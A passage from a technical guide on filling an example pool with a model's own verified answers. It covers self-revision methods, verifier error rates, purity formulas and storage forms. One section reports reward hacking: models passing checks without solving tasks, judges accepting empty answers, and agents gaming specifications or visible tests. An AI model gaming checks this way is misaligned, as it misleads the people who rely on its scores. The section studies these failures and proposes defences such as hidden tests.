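Adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left accuracy unchanged, so long prompts weren't the cause either. The main problem was that models explored less after seeing an earlier solution. In one chain, a model assumed that sums of cubes were spread evenly over the possible remainders and answered 147 instead of the correct 735. The next solution repeated the assumption, the working and the answer almost word for word. With several solutions in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote fewer than 2,000 tokens of reasoning on average, although nothing limited the length of its reasoning.

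### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods try to keep what is useful in earlier attempts without narrowing the search. They differ mostly in what they show the model before its next attempt.

*Test-Time Recursive Self-Improvement*, a method from *Beyond Self-Consistency* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), shows the model only the question and its own latest full solution, without the hidden reasoning behind it. The prompt calls the solution "a previous attempt", doesn't indicate whether it is right, and instructs the model to solve the problem independently. Each new solution replaces the last, so the prompt doesn't keep growing.

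With ten revisions, Qwen3-4B's average score on five maths competitions rose from 55.8% to 64.3%. The paper's headline gains are larger because the full method also trains the weights. On two of the competitions, the standard version scored 63.6%, up from 53.8% with one attempt. Telling the model to check and correct the previous solution gave 60.4%, and showing it only that solution's final answer gave 59.3%. Showing it a solution to a different question lowered the score to 50.6%.

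A simple model describes how accuracy changes along the chain. If each revision fixes a wrong answer with probability f and breaks a correct one with probability r, then accuracy A becomes

A(1 − r) + (1 − A)f

after the next revision, and eventually settles at f/(f + r). Revision therefore helps only if the first attempt's accuracy is below that level. In the standard version, f was 3.8% and r was 2.0%, which puts the limit at about 65%.

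When a verifier stops the chain at the first correct answer, r no longer matters. The version with an unrelated solution had the worst final accuracy but the highest fix rate, 14.4%. Part of that rate comes from answers changing back and forth on questions the model often gets right. Still, it suggests that a system with a good verifier should put less weight on preserving correct answers and more on trying something new.

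One of the competition problems is another example of this. A stick has one red end, and someone repeatedly picks a piece at random and halves it. The task is to find the expected length of the red-end piece after five splits. Of eleven independent answers, three were 1/10 and two were the correct 63/256, so a majority vote picked the wrong one. The chain of revisions reached 63/256 only at its eleventh attempt. A verifier that could recognise the right answer would have found it among the independent samples too.

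Revising can still take fewer tokens than repeated sampling, because the model writes less when it has a solution to build on. The chain outperformed a vote over ten samples by its fifth attempt, while generating 69% fewer tokens. This doesn't contradict Gu and colleagues, who counted solutions rather than tokens. The reduction may be smaller for a pool, because a correct answer has to appear only once to enter a pool but must be the most common answer to win a vote.

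**A list of mistakes to avoid.** *Test-time Recursive Thinking*, by Zhuang, Singh and colleagues (2026), has a model solve a problem in rounds. The model plans a different strategy for each attempt, such as dynamic programming for one and a greedy method for another. It then picks the best solution, which for programs it does by writing and running tests. It compares the other solutions with that one and adds what went wrong to a list for the next round. The list mostly contains things not to do, because recording failures worked better than recording successes in a test on maths problems.

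On 203 hard programming problems, eight rounds of two attempts raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 63.5% to 73.9% and that of o3 from 57.1% to 71.9%. Of o4-mini's gain, 3 points came from the strategies and notes and 7.4 from running the tests. Coverage was 2 to 7 points higher than with the same number of independent samples, so the notes helped the search. They led to solutions for 36 problems that ten independent attempts had failed to solve.

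In one of these, a program had to change one string of zeros and ones into another, and each flip cost more when the string contained more ones. The programs failed for four rounds because they never flipped a one that was already correct. By then the notes included the idea that temporarily flipping some of these could lower the cost of the other flips, and the fifth round produced a solution that used it. But with this method, the model also ended up failing about a quarter of the problems it had solved at the start. A system filling a pool of examples can avoid that loss by storing a solution when it first passes an outside check.

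*In-context reinforcement learning* puts all the earlier attempts at a task in the prompt, each with a numerical reward. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) give the model no written criticism. They alternate between asking for an answer unlike the earlier ones and for the best answer it can build from the high-scoring ones.

The researchers tested this on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 scored each step of its own attempts from 0 to 3. After 50 attempts, it had found a correct solution to 90% of the puzzles, compared with 49% for independent sampling, 47% for Self-Refine and 44% for Reflexion. These figures measure coverage, meaning that a puzzle counts as solved if any attempt succeeded. Performance fell when the researchers set every score to zero, and also when they kept only the last three attempts.

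The method showed no such advantage on the AIME maths competition, where Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on solved 80% of problems with this method and 83% with Self-Refine, a difference of one problem. The Game of 24 may suit the method unusually well, because seeing failed combinations directly narrows down what to try next.

*In-Context Policy Optimization* is a variant for cases with no outside reward. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement*, sample several answers in each round and give a reward of 1 to those that agree with the majority. They summarise each answer's reasoning and keep the summary that makes the model's next answers least varied, together with its reward. With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 11% to 30% on AIME 2024. It scored 6% without the selection step and 38% with rewards based on the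 correct answers. Majority rewards therefore gave much of the benefit of true ones, but they can still steer the model toward a wrong answer when the majority is wrong.

Yu and colleagues also proved that a much simplified attention network can learn to imitate an algorithm that favours options with higher past rewards. In their model, the effect of a single wrong reward fades over time if the updates are small enough. This gives some reason to expect that language models can tolerate occasional scoring errors, though the proof does not cover full language models or repeated wrong rewards.

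### When a refined answer becomes an example

In all these methods, earlier attempts help with the query they were made for. A pool reuses the result as an example for a different query, where the record of failures may be much less useful. The note that the lamp is on desk 1, for instance, won't help an agent in another house. In StreamBench, wrong answers lowered accuracy even when the prompt marked them as incorrect, so showing a mistake as an example may do harm even if the mistake could recur.

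The safer default is to store only the version that passed verification, which may not be the last one, because a later revision can introduce an error. The stored solution also has to make sense without the earlier drafts. A sentence such as "unlike the previous attempt, this one counts each customer once" would confuse a model whose prompt doesn't include that attempt, so the system should either remove the sentence or generate a clean final solution and verify the new version.

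Corrections are worth keeping when they show something that isn't obvious from the final answer. For example, if the assistant first counts 240 customers and then adds DISTINCT to get 212, the final SQL doesn't show why DISTINCT is needed. One added line can explain that the joined table has a row for every order. This line is much shorter than the full exchange and doesn't include a faulty query that the model might copy.

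Extra attempts also don't stop easy questions from dominating the pool. In the earlier shop example, where the model gets 20% of the hard questions right, one attempt per question made hard questions 9% of the pool. With up to four attempts, almost every easy question gets in, along with 59% of the hard ones, and the share of hard questions rises to 20%. That is still below the 30% they make up among the questions analysts ask. If the system stored every correct sample instead of one per question, the share would fall back to 9%.

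The hard questions that yield a kept answer are also the easier of the hard ones. If the model can solve half of the hard questions 40% of the time and the rest never, then even with four attempts per question, hard questions make up only 16% of the kept answers. Revision has a similar limit. Stav and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on the text-only multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test, and 78% of its answers were wrong both before and after revision.

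### When the extra attempts are worth it

Independent sampling is a good first choice when software does the checking. It needs no new prompts, and the samples can run at the same time. Four or five attempts are usually enough to fix queries that failed by chance. Sampling is less suitable when a person does the checking, because four candidate SQL queries can take an analyst four times as long to review as one.

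After several failures, revising an answer makes more sense than sampling again if the check gives some detail, such as an error message or a failed test. For programs, Test-time Recursive Thinking is worth trying because it found solutions that repeated sampling missed. Running it for eight rounds of two attempts takes eight further calls to compare the solutions and update the notes. If the only feedback is that the answer is wrong, a few more fresh samples may work just as well as revision.

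In-context reinforcement learning suits tasks with a graded score, where the model can tell that one failure was closer than another. But its prompts grow with each attempt. If each attempt adds L tokens, the model reads 1,225L tokens of earlier work over fifty attempts, compared with 49L when each attempt sees only the one before. Reusing stored computation for the unchanged part of the prompt can reduce the computation needed. The extra computation is hard to justify for a query that a fresh sample would probably solve.

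Revision without an outside check may still improve the answer a user receives, particularly on tasks like SAT. But it is a poor way to collect examples for the pool, because the model's positive assessment of its own revision is weak evidence that the revision is correct.

A new entry is also more valuable if similar queries will come up often. Fifty attempts are probably wasted on a question that an analyst asks once, but they may be worthwhile for a report that the shop runs every week. The system can make those attempts overnight, when nobody is waiting, and send the engineer the questions it still fails to answer.

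## Checking an answer before it enters the pool

A wrong answer can enter the pool only if the verifier accepts it. Verifiers differ in what they examine. The table lists six, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Verifier | What a pass establishes | How a wrong answer can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | The formal statement differs from the intended problem |
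| Software tests | The program gave the expected output on the tested inputs | It fails on inputs nobody tested |
| Success reported by the environment | The final state meets the programmed goal | The goal condition is too loose |
| User approval | A person was satisfied with what they saw | The fault wasn't visible |
| Agreement among samples | The model tends to give this answer | The model tends to make this mistake |
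| Judging model | A model found the answer acceptable | The answer looks right, or the judge makes the same mistake |

The order is only a guide. An analyst who recalculates a figure by hand is a better check than two careless software tests.

### Proof checkers, tests and environments

Lean is a language for writing proofs that software can check. When it accepts a proof, the main remaining risk is that the statement being proved is flawed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty verifiers, most of them about training language models. One study audited five sets of formal problems and reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. Another tested a system that translates a model's answer into a formal statement and then tries to prove it. Only 84.5% of the answers that passed were correct.

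Wrong answers can also pass software tests. In SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, a repair counts as successful if it passes the project's tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimates that 11.0% of the passing repairs are wrong. Of 22 wrong repairs that the researchers identified by hand, 11 would have passed even if all the developers' tests had been run.

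*SWE-ABS* (2026) made the tests stricter and examined 100 repairs that passed the old tests but failed the new ones. The logic was wrong in 47, and 35 handled the main case but missed others. For 53 of the 500 tasks, the stricter tests also required details specific to the official repair, so they could have rejected valid alternatives. The researchers corrected those tests.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives an example of an incorrect solution passing its tests. The program had to return only the positive numbers from a list. One solution also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the test lists contained only whole numbers.

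If nobody has written tests, a model can write them, but model-written tests tend to reject too many valid answers. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote checks for agents' work. Depending on the model, the checks accepted between 3.7% and 20.8% of invalid solutions, but only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's checks accepted none of the solutions designed to fool them, but only 23% of the valid ones. A pool filtered by such a check would contain few invalid answers but would grow slowly.

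An environment's report of success can be very reliable in a game, where the software tracks the exact position of every object. But a script that grades an agent's work on ordinary software may check only a few traces of that work. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of such scripts in which 13 leading models exploited loopholes at rates between 0% and 22.3%. Fixing the scripts cut the rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the agents' success on the tasks.

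### Users, agreement and judging models

User approval is a proxy for a good answer, as Rogero (2026) notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. How much an approval establishes depends on how carefully the user checked the answer. An analyst might approve a figure after comparing it with the monthly report, or only because it sounded about right. No general error rate covers both cases, so an operator has to measure the rate for their own system, for example by having someone recheck fifty approved answers. The absence of feedback is weaker evidence than approval, because a dissatisfied user may have left without responding.

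A system can check an answer without a user by asking the same question several times and accepting the most common answer. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, that answer was wrong on 26% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and on 73% of those in AIME 2024. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per problem and found many problems where the correct answer appeared, but too rarely to be the most common.

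The survey also describes a training run that rewarded each sample for matching the majority answer. At the start, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. When the majority was wrong, most of the other samples were wrong in different ways, so they rightly received no reward. A pool stores the majority answer itself, so the relevant figure is 37%.

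Models that judge answers usually err towards accepting them. Gupta and Joshi found that one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A program that compared answers by fixed rules accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Similarly, in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), 14.75% of 400 responses passed a small judge but failed a strict symbolic check. The judge isn't always wrong in these cases. When a much stronger judge accepted answers that the strict check rejected, about 68% of the disagreements came from answers the check couldn't read or from faulty reference answers.

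Many of these judges could compare the answer with a known solution, which a working assistant doesn't have. One judge without a known solution accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% from a stronger one, whose mistakes were presumably more convincing. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Zhou (2026) likewise finds in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a model shown an answer doesn't reliably judge whether it is right.

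Using the same model to answer and to judge makes it more likely that a wrong answer will pass. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Models that solved problems better were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from related models. Models accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions more closely resembled their own. Checking also helped more with maths and logic puzzles than with factual questions, where a judge needs much the same knowledge as the model that answered.

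Reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own work, and Lu and colleagues suggest this is because they already check it while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but in 1 to 2% of those from older models. A judge from a different model family is therefore the better choice, but adding many judges helps little more. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes.

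### From error rates to purity

The earlier purity formula comes from counting the answers that pass. As before, p is the model's accuracy. The verifier's rates for accepting correct and wrong answers are now t (the true-pass rate) and f (the false-pass rate). Out of N answers, Npt are correct and accepted, and N(1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. Dividing the correct accepted answers by all accepted answers gives

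purity = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

A fairly good verifier might accept 95% of correct answers (t = 0.95) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.10). If the model is right 60% of the time, then out of 100 answers, 57 of the 60 correct ones and 4 of the 40 wrong ones pass. Purity, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is 57/61, or 93%. If the model is right 20% of the time, 19 of the 20 correct answers and 8 of the 80 wrong ones pass, so purity is 19/27, or 70%.

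The same relation is simpler in odds:

correct : wrong among accepted answers = (p / (1 − p)) × (t / f).

The verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f, which is 9.5 here. A check that rejects many correct answers can still produce a clean pool if it rejects wrong ones even more reliably. For the MATH-500 judge, t/f is only about 2.5, so 79% of the answers in its pool would be correct at p = 0.6 and 38% at p = 0.2.

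Lu and colleagues call the difference between purity and p the *verifier gain*. In the example with t = 0.95 and f = 0.10, the gain is 33 points at p = 0.6 and 50 points at p = 0.2, so the verifier helps most on the hard queries.

The formula also treats t and f as constants, which overestimates purity on hard queries. If the verifier accepts only 51% of correct answers on those queries, as the judge without reference solutions did, purity at p = 0.2 falls from 70% to 56%, even if f stays at 0.10.

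A second check can help a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If an answer must pass two such checks, each with t = 0.95 and f = 0.10, the combined rates are t = 0.90 and f = 0.01, and purity at p = 0.2 rises to 96%. Two judges from the same model family will fall well short of that. Running the SQL on a small database with known contents and then asking a judge whether it answers the question might get closer, because the two checks test different things.

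### How retries let more wrong answers in

The previous section's advice to sample again after a failure has a cost once the verifier is imperfect. Suppose the model can't solve a query at all, and each wrong answer has a 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is

1 − 0.9^10 = 65%.

The system then stores a wrong answer, although the verifier would have rejected any single attempt 90% of the time.

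Retries lower the pool's purity because real queries differ in p. If every query had the same p, retries would add entries without changing purity. Suppose the model answers half of the queries correctly 40% of the time and never solves the other half. With one attempt at each of 100 queries, the pool gains 19 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, so it is 70% pure. With up to ten attempts, it gains 43 correct answers and 39 wrong ones, and purity falls to 52%. Most of the extra wrong answers come from the queries the model can't solve, because it retries them until a wrong answer passes the check or it runs out of attempts.

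Answers that pass on later attempts are therefore less likely to be correct. In this example, an answer accepted on the first attempt is correct 70% of the time, compared with 34% for one accepted on the fifth. A system could record the attempt number and require a second check for any answer that passed after the third attempt.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on simple programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to find false passes. A correct program earned one point, a false pass lost a fixed number of points, and a task with no passing program earned nothing. When the penalty for a false pass was four points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even if computation was free. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts.

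Weaker models also produced more false passes. Some produced so many that, even with unlimited retries, they could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. Their false passes also tended to be worse examples because their naming and formatting were poorer than in the correct programs.

The calculation assumes that the verifier errs at random, but software tests give the same result on the same program every time. If they miss a certain kind of mistake, each retry gives the model another chance to write a program that contains it and passes. At the shop, SQL without DISTINCT passes whenever the customers in question have ordered only once, so f for that mistake is close to 1, whatever the average over all mistakes.

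### Selecting examples without outside feedback

In 2023, researchers tried to do without tests, users and labels. Their methods built a small set of examples from the model's own answers, which they either left unchecked or checked using the model's consistency.

**Self-ICL** does not check the model's answers. Given the user's query and a description of the task, the model writes three new questions of the same kind and answers each in a separate prompt. The system then puts the three questions and answers ahead of the user's query. Chen and colleagues tested this on 23 difficult tasks with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Average accuracy rose from 50.8% to 53.9%, with gains on 18 tasks. When the model also wrote out its reasoning, the average rose from 53.2% to 55.5%, matching the average with three real examples.

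Correct answers explain only part of the gain. When Chen and colleagues replaced the model's answers with random ones, the examples still helped, though less. The questions probably showed the model the format and the range of possible answers. On one task, Temporal Sequences, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 35.6%, but wrong answers can't have been the main cause, because real examples also reduced it, to 39.2%.

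The invented questions may also be too similar to the user's query, and a model tends to copy the answer from a near-identical example. The prompt therefore specified that the questions should be new, diverse and creative. Without those words, the questions were more similar to the query and accuracy was lower.

**Consistency-based Self-Adaptive Prompting** (COSP) uses agreement as a filter. The method, from Wan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Self-Adaptive Prompting*, starts with a set of questions without labels and proceeds as follows:

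1. Sample seven chains of thought for each question.
2. Keep the chains that reach the most common answer. Discard obviously bad ones, such as arithmetic without any numbers.
3. Measure how much the seven answers to each question disagree.
4. Penalise chains that repeat themselves.
5. Pick the chain with the best score, then add others one at a time, with a penalty for resembling those already chosen. Never take two chains for the same question.
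6. Put the chosen chains, usually five, in the prompt. Sample seven new answers to each question and take a majority vote over all fourteen.

The measure of disagreement in the third step is the normalised entropy,

H = −(Σ qᵢ log qᵢ) / log m,

where m is the number of samples and qᵢ is the share that gave answer i. If all seven samples agree, H = 0. If all seven differ, H = 1. If five agree and the other two each give a different answer, H = 0.41. Low values are better.

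For the fourth step, the method splits a chain into phrases, computes the embedding of each and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs to get R. It then puts H and R on a common scale and looks for the lowest H + 0.2R. The penalty for resembling earlier picks also has a weight of 0.2. R measures repetition, which matters because models copy it. In one test, a correct example repeated the line "He bought 21 + 8 = 29 games in total" several times. Given this example and a new problem about a boy with 11 dollars, the model repeatedly wrote that he had 11 dollars and never reached an answer.

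COSP raised the average accuracy of PaLM-62B, a Google model, on six sets of reasoning problems from 55.9% to 66.3%, nearly matching the 66.4% it reached with five handwritten examples. Average accuracy rose from 80.3% to 83.8% for the larger PaLM-540B and from 38.3% to 54.0% for GPT-3. Both sides of each comparison used a majority vote over the same number of samples, so the gains didn't come from voting alone.

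Auto-CoT, a rival method, chose varied questions and used the model's answers without filtering them. With those examples, PaLM-62B scored 49.6%, lower than with no examples, while PaLM-540B scored 83.4%, almost the same as with COSP. PaLM-540B made fewer mistakes in its examples, and most of them were small slips rather than nonsense.

**Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting** (USP) extends the idea to tasks where exact agreement isn't a useful measure. Wan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting*, use a different score for each of three types of task:

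- For classification, the score is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the possible labels. The method picks examples for every label, because a model may be much more confident about some labels than others.
- For short answers, the score is the same entropy across samples as in COSP.
- For long answers such as summaries, the method samples six and measures how many words and phrases they share. It then generates a fresh answer to each of the best-scoring queries and uses that as the example.

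USP needs only 64 unlabelled queries per task, and it generates one final answer rather than taking a vote. With PaLM-540B, it raised average accuracy on 15 classification tasks from 68.2% to 73.8%, compared with 73.3% for human-labelled examples. On five sets of short-answer questions, it raised the average from 52.4% to 60.6%, compared with 62.0% for human-labelled examples.

Examples picked at random from the model's own answers did nearly as well, at 72.5% and 58.9%. On those tasks, most of the benefit came from having examples, and the confidence filter added one or two points. The filter mattered more for summaries, where random examples raised the word-overlap score only from 19.3 to 19.6, while USP raised it to 24.9.

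### Why a confident shared error passes

Entropy measures how varied the answers are, not how likely they are to be right. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to some question 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 70% of the time. Among seven samples, that wrong answer has an outright majority with probability 87%. With many more samples, that majority becomes even more likely. If the errors were scattered over many answers instead, the correct answer could get the most votes with far less than half of the total.

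This happened to COSP with GPT-3 on grade-school maths, where accuracy fell from 10.2% to 8.7%. Wan and colleagues printed four of the examples COSP had chosen, and three were wrong. In one, firefighters want to raise $6,300 and have raised $2,100 in the first three hours, and the question asks for the total number of hours. The model divided 6,300 by 2,100 and answered 3, but that is the number of three-hour periods, so the correct answer is 9. Several samples could easily contain the same mistake, and COSP then gave the model this wrong solution as an example to follow.

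Starting with five labelled examples turned this loss into a small gain, from 16.7% with labelled examples alone to 17.7%. The labelled examples made consistency a better guide to correctness. Consistency seems to work as a filter only when the model is already fairly good at the task.

Agreement also means less when there are few possible answers. Even if a model guesses at random on a yes-or-no question, at least four of seven samples will always agree. A four-to-three split gives H = 0.35, which looks better than the 0.41 for five matching answers to an arithmetic problem. COSP avoids this comparison because it ranks questions within one task. If a pool mixed tasks and used a single entropy threshold, it would fill up with yes-or-no answers that the model had guessed.

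### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A verifier that compares final answers can't detect bad reasoning behind a correct answer. In one of the examples COSP selected, the question was what a woodworker had to do because the wood was still rough. GPT-3 reasoned that the woodworker first had to petrify the wood, then sand it, then warp it, but still chose the correct answer, "sanded". Gupta and Joshi point out that whether this counts as a false pass depends on what the verifier is meant to establish.

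Bad reasoning reaches the right answer more often when a question has fewer possible answers. Suppose a model reasons soundly about 60% of yes-or-no questions and effectively guesses on the rest. Half of those guesses are right, so 80% of its answers pass a perfect check of the final answer, and a quarter of the stored examples contain unsound reasoning. If each question had a hundred equally likely answers, less than 1% of the stored examples would be unsound.

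Having a model read the reasoning helps, but the model misses some flaws. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) used a model to filter out incomplete solutions to maths problems. The researchers looked at 17 cases where this filter disagreed with a stronger model, and in 10 of them the filter had accepted a solution with an important step missing. Models that score each step separately can reward reasoning for its wording. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against such a scorer. When researchers reworded its solutions, 43% of the improvement in its score disappeared.

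A more direct test is to apply the method to a second case. At the shop, the assistant could run its SQL on a small test database in which one customer ordered twice. A query without DISTINCT would return the wrong count there, even if its result on the real data happened to match the monthly report. For an arithmetic problem, the system could change the numbers and check whether the same steps still give the right answer. This takes more work than comparing one result, but it is worth doing because the pool exists to supply methods for new queries.

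A system needn't reject every untidy solution, since wrong worked solutions did little harm in the fixed sets described earlier.

### Passing the check without doing the task

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a check in a way its designer didn't intend. For example, a program might produce the expected outputs for the test inputs but nothing useful for any others. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark that asked models to infer a general rule from labelled cases but checked only the labels. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model listed the labels case by case and never found a rule. Such an answer is a particularly bad example because it shows how to pass the check without solving the problem.

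Judging models can accept answers with no content. In one study in the survey, single symbols and stock reasoning openers passed 80.6% of the time with Llama-3-70B as the judge and 14.6% with GPT-4o. The long-answer version of USP had a milder form of this problem. Models sometimes continued the text they were meant to summarise, and did so consistently enough that the outputs received high confidence scores. USP therefore discards outputs whose scores are abnormally high compared with the rest.

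Reward hacking is best known from training, but it can also arise when a model only revises its work within a prompt. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model act as both author and judge of college application essays. For five rounds, the judge scored each essay against a written rubric and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. People with a background in the humanities also scored the essays against the same rubric, without seeing the earlier drafts.

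With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. A copy of the judge that was given one essay at a time produced scores close to the human ones, so using a model as the judge doesn't by itself explain the gap. The gap was statistically significant only when the author and the judge were given the same number of past rounds, and it was smaller with GPT-4. Pan and colleagues suspect that an author and a judge built on the same model misread the rubric in the same way, and that a shared history reinforces this.

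A system that revises answers before storing them can avoid this set-up. The judge that decides whether to admit an answer should get the query and the final answer in a fresh prompt, without the drafts or the earlier feedback. Ideally, it should also be a different model from the one that guided the revisions.

Stronger models and more objective measures don't remove the problem. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, could learn to game a task's specification without special training, by reflecting on repeated attempts in the prompt. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studied thousands of runs in which agents repeatedly optimised programs using feedback from running them. A central failure was that agents improved their scores on the easy-to-run measure they could see but not on more realistic held-out tasks. A system that maintains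 a pool can use the same safeguard by hiding some tests from the model and running them only on the version it is about to store.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes typical false passes in medicine and science, such as giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a requirement, or counting something as stated when the answer only implied it. Stronger judges made fewer of these mistakes, but they couldn't make up for a rubric that left out an important way to fail. An operator who finds a hacked entry should therefore check the rubric or the tests before replacing the judge.

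### Setting a strict or lenient threshold

Many verifiers have an adjustable threshold, such as the number of samples that must agree or the lowest score a judge may give. A strict threshold lowers both f and t, so the pool grows more slowly but contains fewer mistakes. The right setting depends on how much a wrong entry costs compared with what a correct one is worth. If that ratio is r, an answer with probability q of being correct is worth storing when

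q > r / (1 + r).

If a wrong entry does as much harm as a correct one does good, the probability q that an answer is correct should be above 50% before it enters the pool. If a wrong entry does four times as much harm, q should be above 80%, and if it does nine times as much, above 90%.

The rule applies to the answers that a change of threshold would add, not to the pool as a whole. Suppose a strict setting admits 200 answers, of which 194 are correct, and a lenient one admits 300, of which 264 are correct. Only 70 of the 100 added answers are correct, which is too few when r = 4, so the strict setting is better even though the lenient pool as a whole, at 88% correct, would pass.

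Hard queries need a stricter threshold than easy ones. With t = 0.95, 90% purity allows a false-pass rate of up to 16% when the model is right 60% of the time, but less than 3% when it is right 20% of the time. A judge's score may be too coarse for this adjustment. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that ordinary judges gave both solutions the same score in 27% of comparisons on a benchmark of command-line tasks. If most answers score 4 or 5 out of 5, the operator has only two useful settings, and adding a second check may work better than raising the threshold.

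Choosing a threshold requires some labelled answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the standard approach, selective prediction, which judges a rule by its error rate on the cases it accepts. If someone checks 100 randomly chosen accepted answers and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3% (three divided by the sample size gives a 95% confidence limit). This result holds only for similar queries and the same model, so the operator should repeat the check if either changes.

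The threshold should be strict by default when similar queries arrive often, because another correct answer will soon replace one that was rejected. When correct answers are rare, a lenient threshold makes more sense if a wrong example would do little damage. If it would do serious damage, no threshold works well, and a person should check the answer. At the shop, a thumbs-up might be enough for a simple count of customers, but an analyst should confirm a query that joins four tables before the assistant starts using it as an example.

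## Deciding what form of a solution to store

Once an answer has passed its check, it can be stored in the pool in several forms. The system can keep only the answer, add the reasoning, keep the full record of how the model reached it, turn the solution into reusable code, or have a model draw a general lesson from it. The choice affects how much an entry helps with a different query and whether the check still covers what the pool contains.

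### One question in five forms

Suppose the shop's assistant can now run queries before it answers, and an analyst asks how many customers in Norway placed an order in March. The pool could store the result in any of these forms:

```
BARE ANSWER
  SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT c.id) FROM customers c JOIN orders o ...
  WHERE c.country = 'NO' AND o.placed_on BETWEEN ...

ANSWER WITH REASONING
  The country column holds two-letter codes, so Norway is 'NO'.
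  The join gives one row per order, so count each customer once.
  SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT c.id) ...

TRAJECTORY
  1. Count with country = 'Norway'.        Result: 0
  2. List the values in the column.        Result: DE, JP, NO, ...
  3. Count with country = 'NO'.            Result: 240
  4. Look up the monthly report.           Result: 212
  5. Inspect the joined rows.              Result: some customers repeat
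  6. Count again with DISTINCT.            Result: 212

CODE
  def customers_who_ordered(country_code, first_day, last_day):
      (runs the same SQL with these three values filled in)

LESSON
  When counting customers who ordered, use two-letter country
  codes and count each customer once.
```

| Form | What it keeps | What it loses | What the original check covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | The exact solution, in few words | The reasons for each part | All of it |
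| Answer with reasoning | The reasons as well | The failed attempts | The answer, but not the reasoning |
| Trajectory | Every action and its result | Brevity | The outcome, but not each step |
| Code | A procedure that runs on new inputs | The freedom to change a step partway | The inputs already tried |
| Lesson | The general point | The evidence and often the conditions | Nothing directly |

The last column matters because the monthly report can confirm the figure of 212, but not a general rule that a model wrote afterwards. From the same trajectory, the model might have concluded that every query on the joined tables needs DISTINCT. That rule would make a revenue total wrong, because two orders for the same amount would count as one.

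Lessons drawn from stored solutions can be less reliable than the solutions themselves. Suppose 93% of the stored solutions are correct, and a model draws a sound lesson from 80% of the correct ones and none of the wrong ones. Then only about 74% of the lessons are sound.

### Reusable code and workflows

Code works best when one procedure solves every case. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example. It keeps a single text of strategies and code snippets. After each answer, a second prompt has the model update this text by adding what looks useful, correcting or dropping old entries, and keeping it short. The model doesn't see the correct answers, so it has to judge for itself what worked. Another version first retrieves the three most similar past questions with their answers, then updates the text before the model answers.

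On the Game of 24, this second version raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 10% to 99%. Early in the run, the model wrote a Python program that tries every combination. This is quick because four numbers allow at most 7,680 expressions (24 orders, 64 choices of three operations and 5 ways to place the brackets). The program went into the cheatsheet, and the model reused it for later puzzles.

Two comparisons suggest that the improvement came from the stored program. With the same instructions but an empty cheatsheet, GPT-4o solved 19% of the puzzles. When the prompt contained similar past answers word for word, it solved 6%. A solution to one set of four numbers is little help with another set, whereas the program works for all of them. But the model has to find the program first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which kept doing the arithmetic itself instead of writing a program, improved only from 12% to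 14%.

A stored program is also easier to check than a written lesson, because the system can run it on new inputs. At the shop, the assistant could test its function on a small database with known contents before adding it to the pool.

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) stores *workflows*, which fall between a trajectory and a program. Each workflow describes a common subtask, such as searching for a product, and lists the steps for doing it. Placeholders replace the details, so "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". Later workflows can build on earlier ones. In one run, an agent that had learned to find a place by name extended that workflow to look up the place's zip code.

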